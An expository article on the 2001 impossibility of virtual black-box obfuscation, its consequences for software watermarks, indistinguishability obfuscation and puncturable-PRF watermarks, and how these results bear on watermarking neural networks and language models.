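# The impossibility of program obfuscation (Barak et al., 2001) and what it means for AI watermarks

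## The proof that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible, and its first consequence for watermarks

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it does the same job as before but nobody can make sense of its code. Programmers have long done this informally, by renaming variables, tangling the control flow and adding instructions that do nothing. These changes slow a reader down, but cryptographers wanted a guarantee that understanding the program would be as hard as reading a well-encrypted message without the key. In 2001, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and five colleagues, began a theoretical study of the problem. Its main result was that, under the most natural definition of the guarantee, no method works for all programs. The full version appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2012.

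The same paper contains a shorter result about software watermarks, which are marks, such as the buyer's name, that a vendor places in a program to trace copies that turn up later. The paper shows that, for one kind of mark, no scheme can protect every program. Both results depend on exact definitions, which also determine how far each result applies to AI systems.

### Some terms from cryptography

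A *circuit* is a program with a fixed input length, written as a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. *Black-box access* to a program, also known as oracle access, is the ability to run it on any chosen inputs and see the outputs, but not the code. An algorithm, which may make random choices, is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of its input.

Security here is defined using probabilities that depend on a security parameter $k$, which one can think of as the length of a secret key in bits. A probability is *negligible* if, for every positive polynomial $p$, it is less than $1/p(k)$ for all large enough $k$. For example, $2^{-k}$ is negligible, but $1/k^{100}$ is not.

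A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of cryptography assumes they do. From any one-way function one can build a *pseudorandom function* (PRF), a family of functions, each with its own secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Someone without the key, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, cannot efficiently distinguish it from a function whose outputs are chosen at random.

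### What an obfuscator was supposed to do

Software vendors are the obvious users of an obfuscator. Barak and colleagues imagine that Alice has discovered a fast way to factor integers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses it to break the RSA cryptosystem, without revealing the method. Another vendor might change each copy of a program slightly to identify its buyer, then obfuscate the copy so that the buyer cannot find the change and undo it. Diffie and Hellman had proposed using the idea for encryption in 1976, when no one yet had an example of public-key cryptography. To argue that it might be possible, they suggested scrambling the code of an ordinary secret-key encryption program and publishing the result, so that everyone could encrypt and only the key's owner could decrypt.

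No obfuscator can hide what a program does when it runs. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives two extreme cases. If a program prints your credit card number when it receives the input 0, its obfuscated version will print the number too. If the number is in a comment, which has no effect on the program's behaviour, the obfuscated version should not reveal it. Ideally, the obfuscated code reveals only what one could learn by running it.

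The 2001 definition makes this precise. An obfuscator $O$ turns a circuit $C$ into a circuit $O(C)$ that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. The size limit matters, because without it one could simply publish a table of every input and its output, exponentially long and perfectly uninformative about the original code. The security condition is the *virtual black box* property. For every efficient attacker $A$ who sees the obfuscated code, there must be an efficient simulator $S$ who has only black-box access to $C$ and does about as well:

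$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C))=1]-\Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|})=1]\bigr|\le \text{a negligible function of }|C|.$$

Here $S^C$ stands for $S$ with black-box access to $C$, and the string $1^{|C|}$ merely tells $S$ how large $C$ is.

The attacker in this formula outputs a single bit. One could instead require the simulator to reproduce anything the attacker can produce, but this version fails because the attacker can output the obfuscated program itself, and a simulator cannot write down an equivalent program for a function that is hard to learn from queries. Barak and colleagues therefore used the weakest version they could state, in which the attacker only tries to decide a yes-or-no property of the program. An obfuscator that cannot hide even one bit also fails every stronger definition, so using the weak definition makes the impossibility theorem stronger.

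### The proof for two programs

Pick two secret strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each of $k$ random bits. The first program returns $\beta$ on the input $\alpha$ and zeros on everything else:

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 0^k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second program, $D$, takes a program as its input. It runs that program on $\alpha$ and outputs 1 if the result is $\beta$, and 0 if not. (For programs in general, $D$ has to give up after a polynomial number of steps, since the program it receives might never halt.)

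Now suppose that someone receives two obfuscated programs. The first is either $C$ or a dummy, $Z$, that outputs zeros on every input, and the second is $D$. The recipient must determine whether the first is $C$ or $Z$. Because they have the code of both programs, they can do this in one step by running the second with the first as its input. Obfuscation doesn't change what either program computes, so the output is 1 if the first program is $C$. If it is $Z$, the output is 0 unless $\beta$ consists entirely of zeros, which has probability $2^{-k}$. This works however heavily the obfuscator has scrambled the code of $C$, because $D$ only needs to run that code.

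A user with black-box access is in a hopeless position. Take $k=128$ and suppose the user makes $2^{60}$ queries, which at a billion a second would take about 36 years. As long as only zeros have come back, each query to the first program is a blind guess at $\alpha$ and succeeds with a chance of about $2^{-128}$. Queries to $D$ are no better. The user has to submit a program that maps $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and any given program does so with a chance of $2^{-128}$. Over all the queries, the chance of ever seeing a nonzero answer is about

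$$2^{60}\times 2^{-128}=2^{-68},$$

or one in 300 billion billion. A user who has seen nothing but zeros has no way to tell $C$ from $Z$. The attacker with the code answers correctly almost every time, no simulator comes close, and the virtual black box property fails.

The trick relies on a real difference between having a program and having only black-box access to it. A program is a short text that can be given to another program as input, while black-box access provides no such text. This difference disappears only when a few queries are enough to reconstruct the whole function, so $C$ must be a function that queries cannot reveal.

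### From two programs to one circuit

The definition concerns a single obfuscated program, so the proof combines $C$ and $D$ into one program $F$ that takes an extra selector bit, with $F(0,x)=C(x)$ and $F(1,x)=D(x)$. An attacker who receives the obfuscated $F$ fixes the selector bit to 0 to get a program for $C$ and to 1 to get a program for $D$, then runs the second on the first. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length.

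This attack fails on circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of only one fixed length. Each half that the attacker splits off is about as large as the entire obfuscated circuit, and a circuit is larger than its own input, so the code of the first half is too long to be an input to the second. Giving $D$ a longer input does not help, because that makes both $D$ and the obfuscated circuit larger.

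Barak and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker feed $C$ to $D$ in small pieces. They rebuilt $D$ around a secret encryption key and gave it three functions:

- it hands out encryptions of the bits of $\alpha$, one at a time;
- given two encrypted bits and the name of a logic gate, it returns an encryption of that gate's output;
- given $k$ encrypted bits, it checks whether they decrypt to $\beta$, and if so it reveals $\alpha$.

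The attacker collects the encrypted bits of $\alpha$, then goes through the code of $C$ gate by gate, passing each gate's two encrypted input bits to $D$ and getting the encrypted output bit back. If $C$ has a million gates, this takes about a million short queries. The attacker then has an encryption of $C(\alpha) = \beta$, submits it to $D$, and receives $\alpha$ unencrypted. Running the first half on $\alpha$ then gives a nonzero output if that half is $C$, and zeros if it is $Z$.

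A black-box user can call the same three functions but has no circuit that turns $\alpha$ into $\beta$, and so has nothing useful to compute on the encrypted bits. To prove this, the paper must show that access to the gate function does not weaken the encryption. It does so for a standard type of encryption built from a PRF. To encrypt a bit $b$, one chooses a random string $r$ and sends $r$ together with $f_K(r)\oplus b$, where $f_K$ is the PRF with key $K$ and $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. The proof needs one-way functions for this step, so the theorem is that if one-way functions exist, circuit obfuscators do not.

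For efficient obfuscators, the theorem holds without assuming that one-way functions exist. Suppose that an efficient obfuscator exists. Take the small program that outputs a secret bit $b$ on a secret input $\alpha$ and 0 on every other input, and obfuscate it using random coins $r$. The map from $(\alpha,b,r)$ to the obfuscated code is easy to compute, and anyone who could invert it would learn $b$. But a user with only black-box access can guess $b$ barely better than a coin toss, so $b$ must also be hard to guess from the obfuscated code. The map is therefore a one-way function. But if one-way functions exist then obfuscators do not, which contradicts the supposition. The theorem still relies on the assumption only for obfuscators with unlimited computing time.

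### Unobfuscatable circuits

So far the attacker has learned only one bit. To let the attacker recover the whole program, Barak and colleagues add a third component that, on input $\alpha$, outputs the complete code of $D$ and another random string $\gamma$. An attacker who holds any circuit that computes the same function as the combined one can recover $\alpha$ as before, use it to obtain $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the code of $D$, and reconstruct the original source exactly. Someone with only black-box access cannot distinguish $\gamma$ from random bits. A family of circuits with these two properties is called *unobfuscatable*.

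This result is more damaging than the failure of a definition. An attacker can recover the source from *every* equivalent circuit, so it doesn't matter how the obfuscator produced the circuit. The obfuscator fails even if it has unlimited time, has to work on only a modest fraction of the family, and is told in advance which bit to hide and which attacker to hide it from.

### The objection that the example is contrived

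Barak et al. concede that their counterexample is "somewhat contrived", as counterexamples in impossibility proofs usually are. No vendor sells a program that outputs encryptions of its own secret input. Obfuscation might still work for the programs people care about, and much of the rest of the paper tries to narrow that possibility.

Useful programs can have the same flaw. In any secure digital signature scheme, the signer can also hold an unobfuscatable circuit $C$ with its hidden string $\gamma$, and add to each signature on a message $m$ the value $C(m)$ and the signing key masked with $\gamma$. Someone who only collects signatures gains nothing, because $\gamma$ looks random and the mask hides the key. But someone who has a program that produces these signatures, however scrambled, can use it to rebuild $C$, compute $\gamma$ and unmask the key. Barak and colleagues used similar constructions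 to obtain unobfuscatable secret-key encryption schemes and unobfuscatable pseudorandom functions (PRFs). Diffie and Hellman's suggestion of obfuscating a secret-key encryption program to get a public-key scheme therefore cannot work in general, although it may well work for particular schemes, and public-key encryption does not need it.

These schemes are also contrived, designed only to prove this theorem. But they show that a scheme's security is never enough reason to believe that an obfuscated copy of it is safe, so each scheme needs its own argument. For more natural functions, the paper's evidence is mixed. It cites negative results by Goldwasser and Kalai from 2005, which rely on a stronger definition of security, and positive results for very simple programs, such as those that output 1 on a single secret input and 0 on all others.

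Restricting obfuscation to simple circuits does not help much either. If factoring is hard, there are unobfuscatable circuits in TC0, the class of polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates test whether enough of their inputs are 1. The counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, so a class of programs too weak to contain it is too weak for much of cryptography.

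Another possible way around the impossibility result is to let the obfuscated program make occasional mistakes. The original proof does not cover this case, because the attacker's queries to $D$ depend on the gates of $C$, so a malicious obfuscator could corrupt $D$ at exactly those queries. Barak and colleagues repaired the proof by having the attacker randomise each query. Apart from that randomness, a query then depends only on two bits and one of 16 possible gates, which makes 64 cases. Suppose that, for every input, the obfuscated program errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ over the obfuscator's coin tosses. Each gate query then goes wrong with probability at most $64\varepsilon$, and for negligible $\varepsilon$ the attacker still recovers the source. They left open the looser case, in which the obfuscated program only has to agree with the original on most inputs drawn from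 some fixed distribution. Their theorem also does not rule out weaker guarantees, such as indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that obfuscations of two equivalent programs of equal size be hard to tell apart.

### The watermark theorem

In the paper's definition, a watermarking scheme consists of two algorithms that share a secret key $K$. $\mathrm{Mark}$ puts a message $m$ into a circuit, and $\mathrm{Extract}$ reads it back. The scheme must work for every circuit and every message. The marked circuit must compute exactly the same function as the original (an *exact watermark*) and be at most polynomially larger. To prevent false alarms, for any given circuit, $\mathrm{Extract}$ must return "no mark" under all but a negligible fraction of keys.

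What remains is to say that the mark is hard to remove, and here the authors had to make an allowance. Some functions are exactly learnable from queries. Consider a program that adds up some secret selection of its 128 input bits, modulo 2. A buyer can query it on the 128 inputs that contain a single 1, see which bits count, and write a fresh program that owes nothing to the marked code. No watermark can survive that, however clever. The definition therefore compares the attacker with a simulator, as in the case of obfuscation. For every efficient attacker $A$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that, for every $C$ and $m$,

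$$\Pr[A(\mathrm{Mark}_K(C,m))\text{ is equivalent to }C\text{ and lacks the mark }m]$$
$$\le\ \Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|})\text{ is equivalent to }C]+\text{a negligible term}.$$

The marked code should be of no real help to an attacker trying to produce an unmarked copy. This is a weak requirement on the scheme, because an attacker who removes the mark but introduces one wrong output does not count as successful.

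Even so, no scheme meets it if one-way functions exist, and the proof is short given the unobfuscatable circuits. Suppose we choose $C$ from that family and mark it. The marked copy computes the same function as $C$, so the attacker can rebuild the original source of $C$ from it. That source was chosen independently of the key, so by the condition on false alarms it almost certainly carries no mark, and the attacker almost always succeeds. The simulator almost never does, because it could compute $\gamma$ from any equivalent circuit it produced, which is infeasible with only black-box access. This violates the inequality. For efficient schemes the result again needs no assumption, since an efficient scheme would itself supply a one-way function.

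This argument depends mainly on two conditions, one of which is that the scheme must work for every circuit. The attack applies to a family of circuits built for the purpose, so it does not rule out a scheme that only has to mark certain useful functions. Naccache, Shamir and Stern had already taken that approach in 1999.

The other condition is that marking leaves the function unchanged, which guarantees that the source can be rebuilt from the marked copy. Relaxing this condition alone would not make a scheme work for all circuits. If, for each input, the mark has only a negligible probability of changing the output, the marked copy counts as an approximate implementation of the original, and for some circuits an attacker can recover the source even from that. Relaxing the condition might work for particular programs. Barak and colleagues pointed out that a vendor could change the output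 at one randomly chosen input and use an obfuscator to hide where the change is.

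## Indistinguishability obfuscation, which removes some watermarks and builds others

The virtual black box definition compares an attacker who has the code with a user who can only run the program. Later in the same paper, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker definition without that comparison. An *indistinguishability obfuscator*, or iO, must still preserve the function and keep the growth in size polynomial. The new security condition concerns any two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ that have the same size $k$ and compute the same function. For every efficient attacker $A$,

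$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C_1))=1]-\Pr[A(O(C_2))=1]\bigr|\le \text{a negligible function of }k.$$

An iO therefore hides which of several equivalent programs the author started from. Alice wants to sell a program without revealing her fast factoring method. If another circuit of the same size did the same job without her method, an iO would hide which of the two she had used. But the known alternatives are far larger, so the definition doesn't directly guarantee that her method stays hidden.

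The 2001 proof does not rule out iO. An attacker can recover the source of an unobfuscatable circuit from any equivalent program, so the obfuscations of two equivalent circuits yield the same source and the attack cannot tell them apart. The simpler attack distinguishes a program with a secret from a dummy that outputs only zeros, but the iO condition does not apply to those two programs because they compute different functions.

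### An obfuscator that is too slow

If running time doesn't matter, iO exists. Barak and colleagues gave a construction that replaces $C$ with the alphabetically first circuit of size $|C|$ that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of the same size are therefore replaced by the same circuit, so nobody can tell which one was obfuscated. Finding that first circuit is the slow step. The obvious method compares $C$ with every circuit of that size on every input. For 100-bit inputs, a single comparison can take $2^{100}$ runs, or about $10^{30}$.

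If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve, and the search would be fast. Jain, Lin and Sahai point out in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* that efficient iO would then exist even though nearly all other cryptography would collapse. So iO alone does not guarantee one-way functions, whereas an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator would. Most applications combine iO with a one-way function.

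### Why no obfuscator hides more

Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient iO $O$ hides as much as any other obfuscator could, even though the definition covers only programs that already do the same thing. Suppose someone invents a cleverer obfuscator $O'$, which turns circuits of size $k$ into circuits of size $q(k)$. Take two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ of size $k$, which may compute different functions, and let $\mathrm{Pad}(C_1)$ and $\mathrm{Pad}(C_2)$ be the same circuits with useless gates added until each has size $q(k)$.

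For each $i$, the circuits $\mathrm{Pad}(C_i)$ and $O'(C_i)$ have the same size and compute the same function. The iO condition therefore gives

$$O(\mathrm{Pad}(C_i))\approx O(O'(C_i)),$$

where $\approx$ means that no efficient attacker can tell the two apart. If an attacker could distinguish $O(\mathrm{Pad}(C_1))$ from $O(\mathrm{Pad}(C_2))$, the same attacker could distinguish $O(O'(C_1))$ from $O(O'(C_2))$. But anyone who holds $O'(C_1)$ or $O'(C_2)$ can apply $O$ to it and then run that attacker. So $O'$ would not have hidden the difference either.

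This makes iO useful in proofs. To show that an obfuscated program hides a secret, it is enough to show that some equivalent program of the same size hides it. Nobody has to use that other program or even know how to write it. iO hides as much as any other obfuscator, but that can be very little, since no obfuscator, including iO, conceals the source of an unobfuscatable circuit.

Barak and colleagues also defined a stronger notion, *differing-inputs obfuscation*. It guarantees that anyone who can distinguish the obfuscations of two programs that compute different functions can use that ability to find an input on which the programs disagree.

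### Constructions and what they assume

For twelve years nobody had an efficient candidate for iO. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed one in 2013, and many others followed, but each relied on hardness assumptions made up for the purpose, several of which cryptanalysts broke. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) were the first to base iO entirely on assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons. The version they published in 2021 uses four:

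- *Learning with errors* (LWE). Take many random linear equations in a secret vector, modulo a large number, and add a small error to each right-hand side. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting right-hand sides from random numbers.
- *Learning parity with noise* (LPN), here over large prime fields. This is the same problem, except that most equations are exactly right and a small random fraction have an arbitrary error.
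- A very simple pseudorandom generator. It stretches $n$ random bits into $n^{1+\tau}$ bits that look random, for some constant $\tau>0$, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.
- The *decision linear* assumption (DLIN). In certain groups with a generator $g$, someone who sees $g^x$, $g^y$, $g^{xr}$ and $g^{ys}$ cannot distinguish $g^{r+s}$ from a random element.

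The groups in the last assumption come with a *bilinear map*, which makes it possible to multiply hidden numbers once. This is enough to evaluate quadratic polynomials on secret data, but nothing of higher degree. The construction has to expand a short secret seed into a long pseudorandom string within that limit, and the simple generator generally has too high a degree. Jain and colleagues got around this by publishing the seed encrypted using LPN. Anyone can do the high-degree part of the computation on the public ciphertext. The rare LPN errors spoil only a few positions of the result, so a short piece of secret data is enough to correct them. Decrypting and correcting the result then takes only quadratic polynomials in the secrets. Jain, Lin and Sahai later dropped the LWE assumption, leaving three.

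The 2021 construction needs its assumptions in a strong, *subexponential* form: for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, an efficient attacker's advantage over guessing must be at most $2^{-\lambda^{\varepsilon}}$, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter. The bound must be this small because the security proof goes through the program's inputs one by one, and the attacker's small advantages add up over all $2^n$ inputs of length $n$. If $n=100$, $\varepsilon=1/2$ and $\lambda=10{,}000$, the bound on the total is $2^{100}\times 2^{-100}=1$, which is useless. Raising $\lambda$ to $40{,}000$ lowers it to $2^{-100}$.

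In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, in time $2^{o(n)}$ for $n$ variables. This does not by itself refute subexponential hardness, because the algorithm's exponent, of order $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, is larger than $n^{c}$ for every constant $c<1$ once $n$ is large. Lance Fortnow pointed out in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a 3-SAT algorithm would make every NP problem subexponential only if its exponent were as small as $n^{o(1)}$, and the new algorithm's exponent is far larger.

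Quantum computers are a more definite threat. A large one could efficiently break the assumption about bilinear groups, which would invalidate the construction's security proof. Shortly after Jain, Lin and Sahai posted their work in 2020, three other groups proposed constructions based only on lattice problems, a family that includes LWE. These might resist quantum computers, but each required a new assumption about encryption schemes that encrypt their own keys. In 2021 Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to two of the new assumptions as stated, but did not break the obfuscators themselves. Newer lattice proposals, such as one by Hsieh, Jain and Lin in 2025, also needed new assumptions.

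On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, several of which use lattice problems close to LWE. This is mildly reassuring about the security of LWE, but not about that of bilinear groups.

No known construction of iO is close to practical use. The usual one nests encryption schemes inside each other, one layer for each input bit, so every layer has to run the code of the next, which makes the overhead enormous, though still polynomial.

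### How iO removes exact watermarks

Indistinguishability obfuscation removes exact watermarks, which leave every output of a program unchanged. This may be surprising, since a buyer who cannot read the code should have trouble finding the mark.

After proving their first watermark definition impossible, Barak and colleagues tried the weakest one they could think of. It requires only that every efficient attacker sometimes fails. For each attacker there must be some circuit $C$ and some message $m$ for which the attacker removes the mark with probability at most $1-1/p(|C|)$, where $p$ is a polynomial. A scheme could meet this definition even if attackers removed the mark from every program 99% of the time.

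Even this is incompatible with iO. Suppose that such a scheme exists, with an efficient $\mathrm{Extract}$ algorithm, and that an efficient iO exists too. The attacker simply obfuscates the marked program:

1. Let $M=\mathrm{Mark}_K(C,m)$ be the marked program. The attacker outputs $O(M)$, which computes the same function as $C$, because neither marking nor obfuscation changes any output.
2. For comparison, take the unmarked $C$ and add useless gates until it is as large as $M$. Call the result $C'$. (The proof assumes that the size of a marked program depends only on the size of the original when the message and key have that same length, so that the size itself gives nothing away.)
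3. $C'$ and $M$ have the same size and compute the same function. By the definition of iO, no efficient test can distinguish $O(C')$ from $O(M)$.
4. $\mathrm{Extract}_K$ is an efficient test. Since the key played no part in producing $O(C')$, the condition on false alarms means that $\mathrm{Extract}_K$ finds $m$ there with only negligible probability.
5. $\mathrm{Extract}_K$ must therefore also find $m$ in $O(M)$ with only negligible probability. Otherwise it would distinguish the two. So the attacker almost always succeeds, for every $C$ and $m$, which contradicts the definition of the scheme.

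If $\mathrm{Extract}_K$ found the message in even 1% of the obfuscated marked programs, it could be used to distinguish them from obfuscated unmarked programs, in which it practically never finds the message. An iO does not allow a gap of that size between the two rates.

The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the scheme works. The attack applies to every program, whereas the earlier watermark theorem relied on specially built unobfuscatable circuits and left open the possibility of exact watermarks for particular useful functions. If efficient iO exists, those watermarks are impossible too, at least against an attacker who has enough computing power to run the obfuscator. With today's constructions, nobody has enough to run it on ordinary software.

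### Marks at hidden inputs

Step 3 of the proof fails if marking changes the function, because the iO condition no longer applies to $C'$ and $M$. Barak and colleagues' suggestion of hiding a change at one random input therefore remains possible. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2015; STOC 2016; journal version 2018) developed the idea into full schemes. These relax the correctness condition slightly by letting the marked program err with negligible probability, which a user would never notice.

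An iO does not automatically hide such a change, because the changed program and the original compute different functions. Cohen and colleagues therefore use *puncturable* PRFs, which let the owner of a key $K$ produce a punctured key $K\{z\}$ that computes the function $F_K$ everywhere except at one chosen input $z$. Even someone who has the punctured key cannot distinguish $F_K(z)$ from a random string. Puncturable PRFs exist if one-way functions do. In the standard construction, each input is a path down a binary tree of secret seeds, and the punctured key consists of the seeds just beside the path to $z$, which is 128 seeds for a 128-bit input.

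A simplified scheme shows how this hides a mark. The vendor picks a secret random input $z$ and a random output $r$, and writes the program

$$M(x)=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } x=z\\ F_K(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The buyer receives $O(M)$. To test a suspicious copy, the vendor runs it on $z$ and checks whether the output is $r$. An unrelated program has almost no chance of passing if the outputs are long.

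If a buyer makes a copy that agrees with $F_K$ on 99% of inputs, the mark probably survives. To show this, we change the program the buyer received in three steps that the buyer cannot detect. First, we replace $K$ with the punctured key $K\{z\}$. The program never uses $F_K(z)$, so its function stays the same and iO hides the replacement (with padding to keep the size equal). Next, we replace $r$ with the true value $F_K(z)$, which the buyer cannot detect because the punctured key does not reveal that value. The program now computes $F_K$ on every input, so we can use iO again to replace it with the plain, unmarked program for $F_K$.

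This last program contains no information about $z$. If a buyer makes a copy of it that is correct on 99% of inputs, the copy will be correct at the random input $z$ with probability 99%. If the copy returned the stored value at $z$ noticeably less often in the original situation, the vendor's test could be used to detect one of the three changes. So the real mark also survives with probability 99%, up to a negligible difference. The argument does not depend on how the buyer made the copy. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with Nishimaki's 2013 work, which did not cover arbitrary removal strategies.

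With more hidden inputs, the vendor can recognise much worse copies. If a copy is right on only 1% of inputs and there are 2,000 independent hidden inputs, 20 marks survive on average. The chance that none survives is $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion.

An attacker can break the simplified scheme if the vendor also marks programs that customers supply and uses the same hidden inputs for every program. The attacker submits a program of their own and keeps the original, then builds a copy of someone else's marked program that first runs both versions of the attacker's program on each input. Where the two versions disagree, the copy outputs nonsense, which destroys the mark even though the attacker never learned where it was.

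Cohen and colleagues prevented this by making the hidden inputs depend on the program. There are many of these inputs, but they look random and make up a negligible fraction of all possible inputs. The schemes remain secure even when attackers can have programs of their choice marked. Placing a mark requires a secret key, but anyone can check for one.

Assuming iO, their result covers every puncturable PRF. If a mark carries no message and shows only that a program is marked, an attacker cannot feasibly remove it while keeping the copy correct on at least a fraction $1/p(k)$ of inputs, for any fixed polynomial $p$. If the mark carries a message, such as the buyer's name, the same guarantee requires the copy to be correct on at least a fraction $1/2+1/p(k)$ of inputs, slightly more than half.

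The threshold of one half is unavoidable. An attacker with two programs, one marked with Alice's name and the other with Bob's, can write a program that runs the first on inputs starting with 0 and the second on inputs starting with 1. The combined program agrees with each marked program on half of the inputs, but the extraction algorithm can return only one name.

### PRFs that still cannot be watermarked

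Cohen and colleagues also constructed PRFs that cannot be watermarked even when the marked program is allowed a few errors. These PRFs are related to the unobfuscatable circuits. Given any program that agrees with such a PRF on nearly all inputs, an attacker can recover enough information to compute the PRF on every input, and can then write a new program without the mark. Moving the mark to other hidden inputs does not help, because the attacker does not need to find it.

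Such a PRF cannot be puncturable. A punctured key gives a program that is correct on every input but one, so an attacker could use that program to recover the whole function, including the value that puncturing is supposed to hide. The positive result for puncturable PRFs is therefore consistent with the negative result for these functions. Whether a vendor can watermark a PRF depends on how much an almost correct copy reveals about the rest of the function.

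## Watermarks in a model's weights and behaviour

A trained neural network with fixed weights is a program. It takes an input of fixed size and does arithmetic on numbers of limited precision, so a circuit can compute the same function. The 2001 results therefore apply more directly to watermarks in a model than to watermarks in the text it produces. Whether they rule out a particular scheme depends on what the scheme is meant to guarantee.

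### Which conditions neural networks meet

The watermark theorem concerns schemes that work for every program, and a scheme promised for every neural network runs into it. If factoring is hard, some unobfuscatable circuits consist of a few layers of threshold gates, and neurons can do the work of such gates. Modern networks mostly use ReLU neurons, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, but two of these are enough to imitate a gate with threshold $t$. If $s$ is the number of inputs that are 1, then

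$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)$$

is 1 when $s\ge t$ and 0 otherwise. So for some networks, anyone who holds a marked copy can rebuild the unmarked original.

Someone would have to build these networks by hand, around secret strings and encryption keys. A scheme that only has to mark trained image classifiers or language models does not need to work on them, so the theorem does not rule it out.

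The attack with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) works on any network whose mark leaves every output unchanged. Most model watermarks change the outputs slightly, because the owner trains the mark into the weights or adds noise to them. Extending the impossibility proof to programs that make occasional mistakes doesn't help the attacker much either. The extended proof allows only a negligible chance of error on each input, whereas a mark in a language model may shift almost every probability the model computes.

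None of this shows that good model watermarks exist. The attacker in the 2001 definition must reproduce the original function exactly, but a thief needs only a model that is about as good. A useful model watermark has to resist this easier kind of removal too.

### Models that sample their outputs

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a sampling program then draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, while the theorems discussed so far concern programs that always give the same answer to the same input.

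Barak and colleagues also studied random programs, beginning with those that take no input and only produce samples. An obfuscator for these must preserve the distribution of the samples, and the obfuscated program should reveal no more than a supply of samples would. If one-way functions exist, this is impossible when the attacker may output a whole string instead of one bit. The counterexample is a program that prints random messages, each with an authentication tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The attacker outputs the obfuscated program itself. A simulator that has seen only 1,000 tagged messages would have to write a program that also produces random tagged messages. But someone with the key could draw 1,001 samples from that program and check that they were all different and valid, in which case at least one would be a forgery. Whether obfuscation is possible against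 attackers who output a single bit remained open.

A language model takes random bits as well as a prompt. The main impossibility theorem also applies to such randomized programs. An ordinary program is a randomized program that ignores its random bits, so an obfuscator for all randomized programs would also work for all ordinary ones. The same reasoning extends the watermark theorem to schemes that must mark every randomized program without changing its output distribution, although Barak and colleagues do not state this.

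Sampling makes little difference once the weights are public, because the token probabilities are a fixed function of the prompt. Anyone with the weights can compute those probabilities and draw tokens using their own random numbers.

### Backdoors as proof of ownership

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues marked image classifiers with a *backdoor*, a set of trigger inputs to which the model has learned to give unusual answers. The owner collects 100 abstract images, gives each a random label, and trains the model on them with the ordinary data. The owner also publishes cryptographic commitments to the images and labels, which fix them without revealing them. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments before a judge, who checks that the labels are wrong and that the suspected model gives them to almost all of the images.

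On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a watermarked network classified 93.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.4% for an unmarked one. The watermarked network gave the chosen label for all 100 trigger images, and the unmarked one did so for 7.

Adi and colleagues cite the 2001 paper once, as an inspiration for their terminology and definitions, but do not use its impossibility theorem. Their definition of *unremovability* requires that no efficient attacker with the marked model, the public commitments and access to correct labels can produce a model that is about as accurate but fails the judge's test.

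They prove that their scheme meets this definition if the backdoor is *persistent*. This means that any method of removing it while keeping the model accurate would produce an equally accurate model in the same time from any starting network, even a useless one. Removing the mark would then be no easier than training a new model. The simulator in the 2001 definition serves a similar purpose, since a scheme doesn't have to resist attackers who could have succeeded without the marked copy. However, the simulator has only queries, while a rival trainer has data and computing time.

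Nobody has proved that ordinary training produces persistent backdoors, so the evidence is experimental. When the owner had included the triggers from the start of training, the mark largely survived further training with as much data and as many passes as the original training. The mark was weaker when the owner had added it to a finished network. On CIFAR-100, resetting the last layer of such a network and retraining all the layers destroyed much of the mark. Adapting a model to a different task also weakened marks that had been there from the start. A network trained on the large ImageNet collection and then retrained for CIFAR-10 gave the chosen label for only 24% of the triggers.

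### Noise in the last layer of a language model

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) put the mark in weights that anyone can download. In the models they consider, the probability of token $i$ is proportional to $e^{\ell_i+b_i}$, where $\ell_i$ depends on the text so far and the *bias* $b_i$ is a constant stored in the last layer. The owner adds independent Gaussian noise $\Delta_i$, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, to every bias and keeps the noise values as the key. A token with noise of $+0.5$ becomes roughly 1.65 times as likely.

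To test a suspicious model with biases $b'_i$, the owner computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b'_i-b_i)\,\Delta_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The sum is about $\varepsilon^2 n$ for an exact copy. The mark also shows in the model's text, where tokens with positive noise turn up more often. The owner can therefore add up the noise values of the different tokens in a passage and see whether the total is suspiciously high.

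The proof of unremovability assumes that, for an attacker who has seen the marked biases, the original ones follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the marked values, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ for each token. Adding the mark moved the biases by a distance of about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. Removing it requires a move of order $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which for a vocabulary of $n = 50{,}000$ tokens is dozens of times as far, ignoring constants. The attacker doesn't know in which direction the original biases lie, and in 50,000 dimensions a step in an arbitrary direction brings the attacker hardly any closer to them. A step long enough to remove the mark therefore takes the model so far from the original that its text should be poor.

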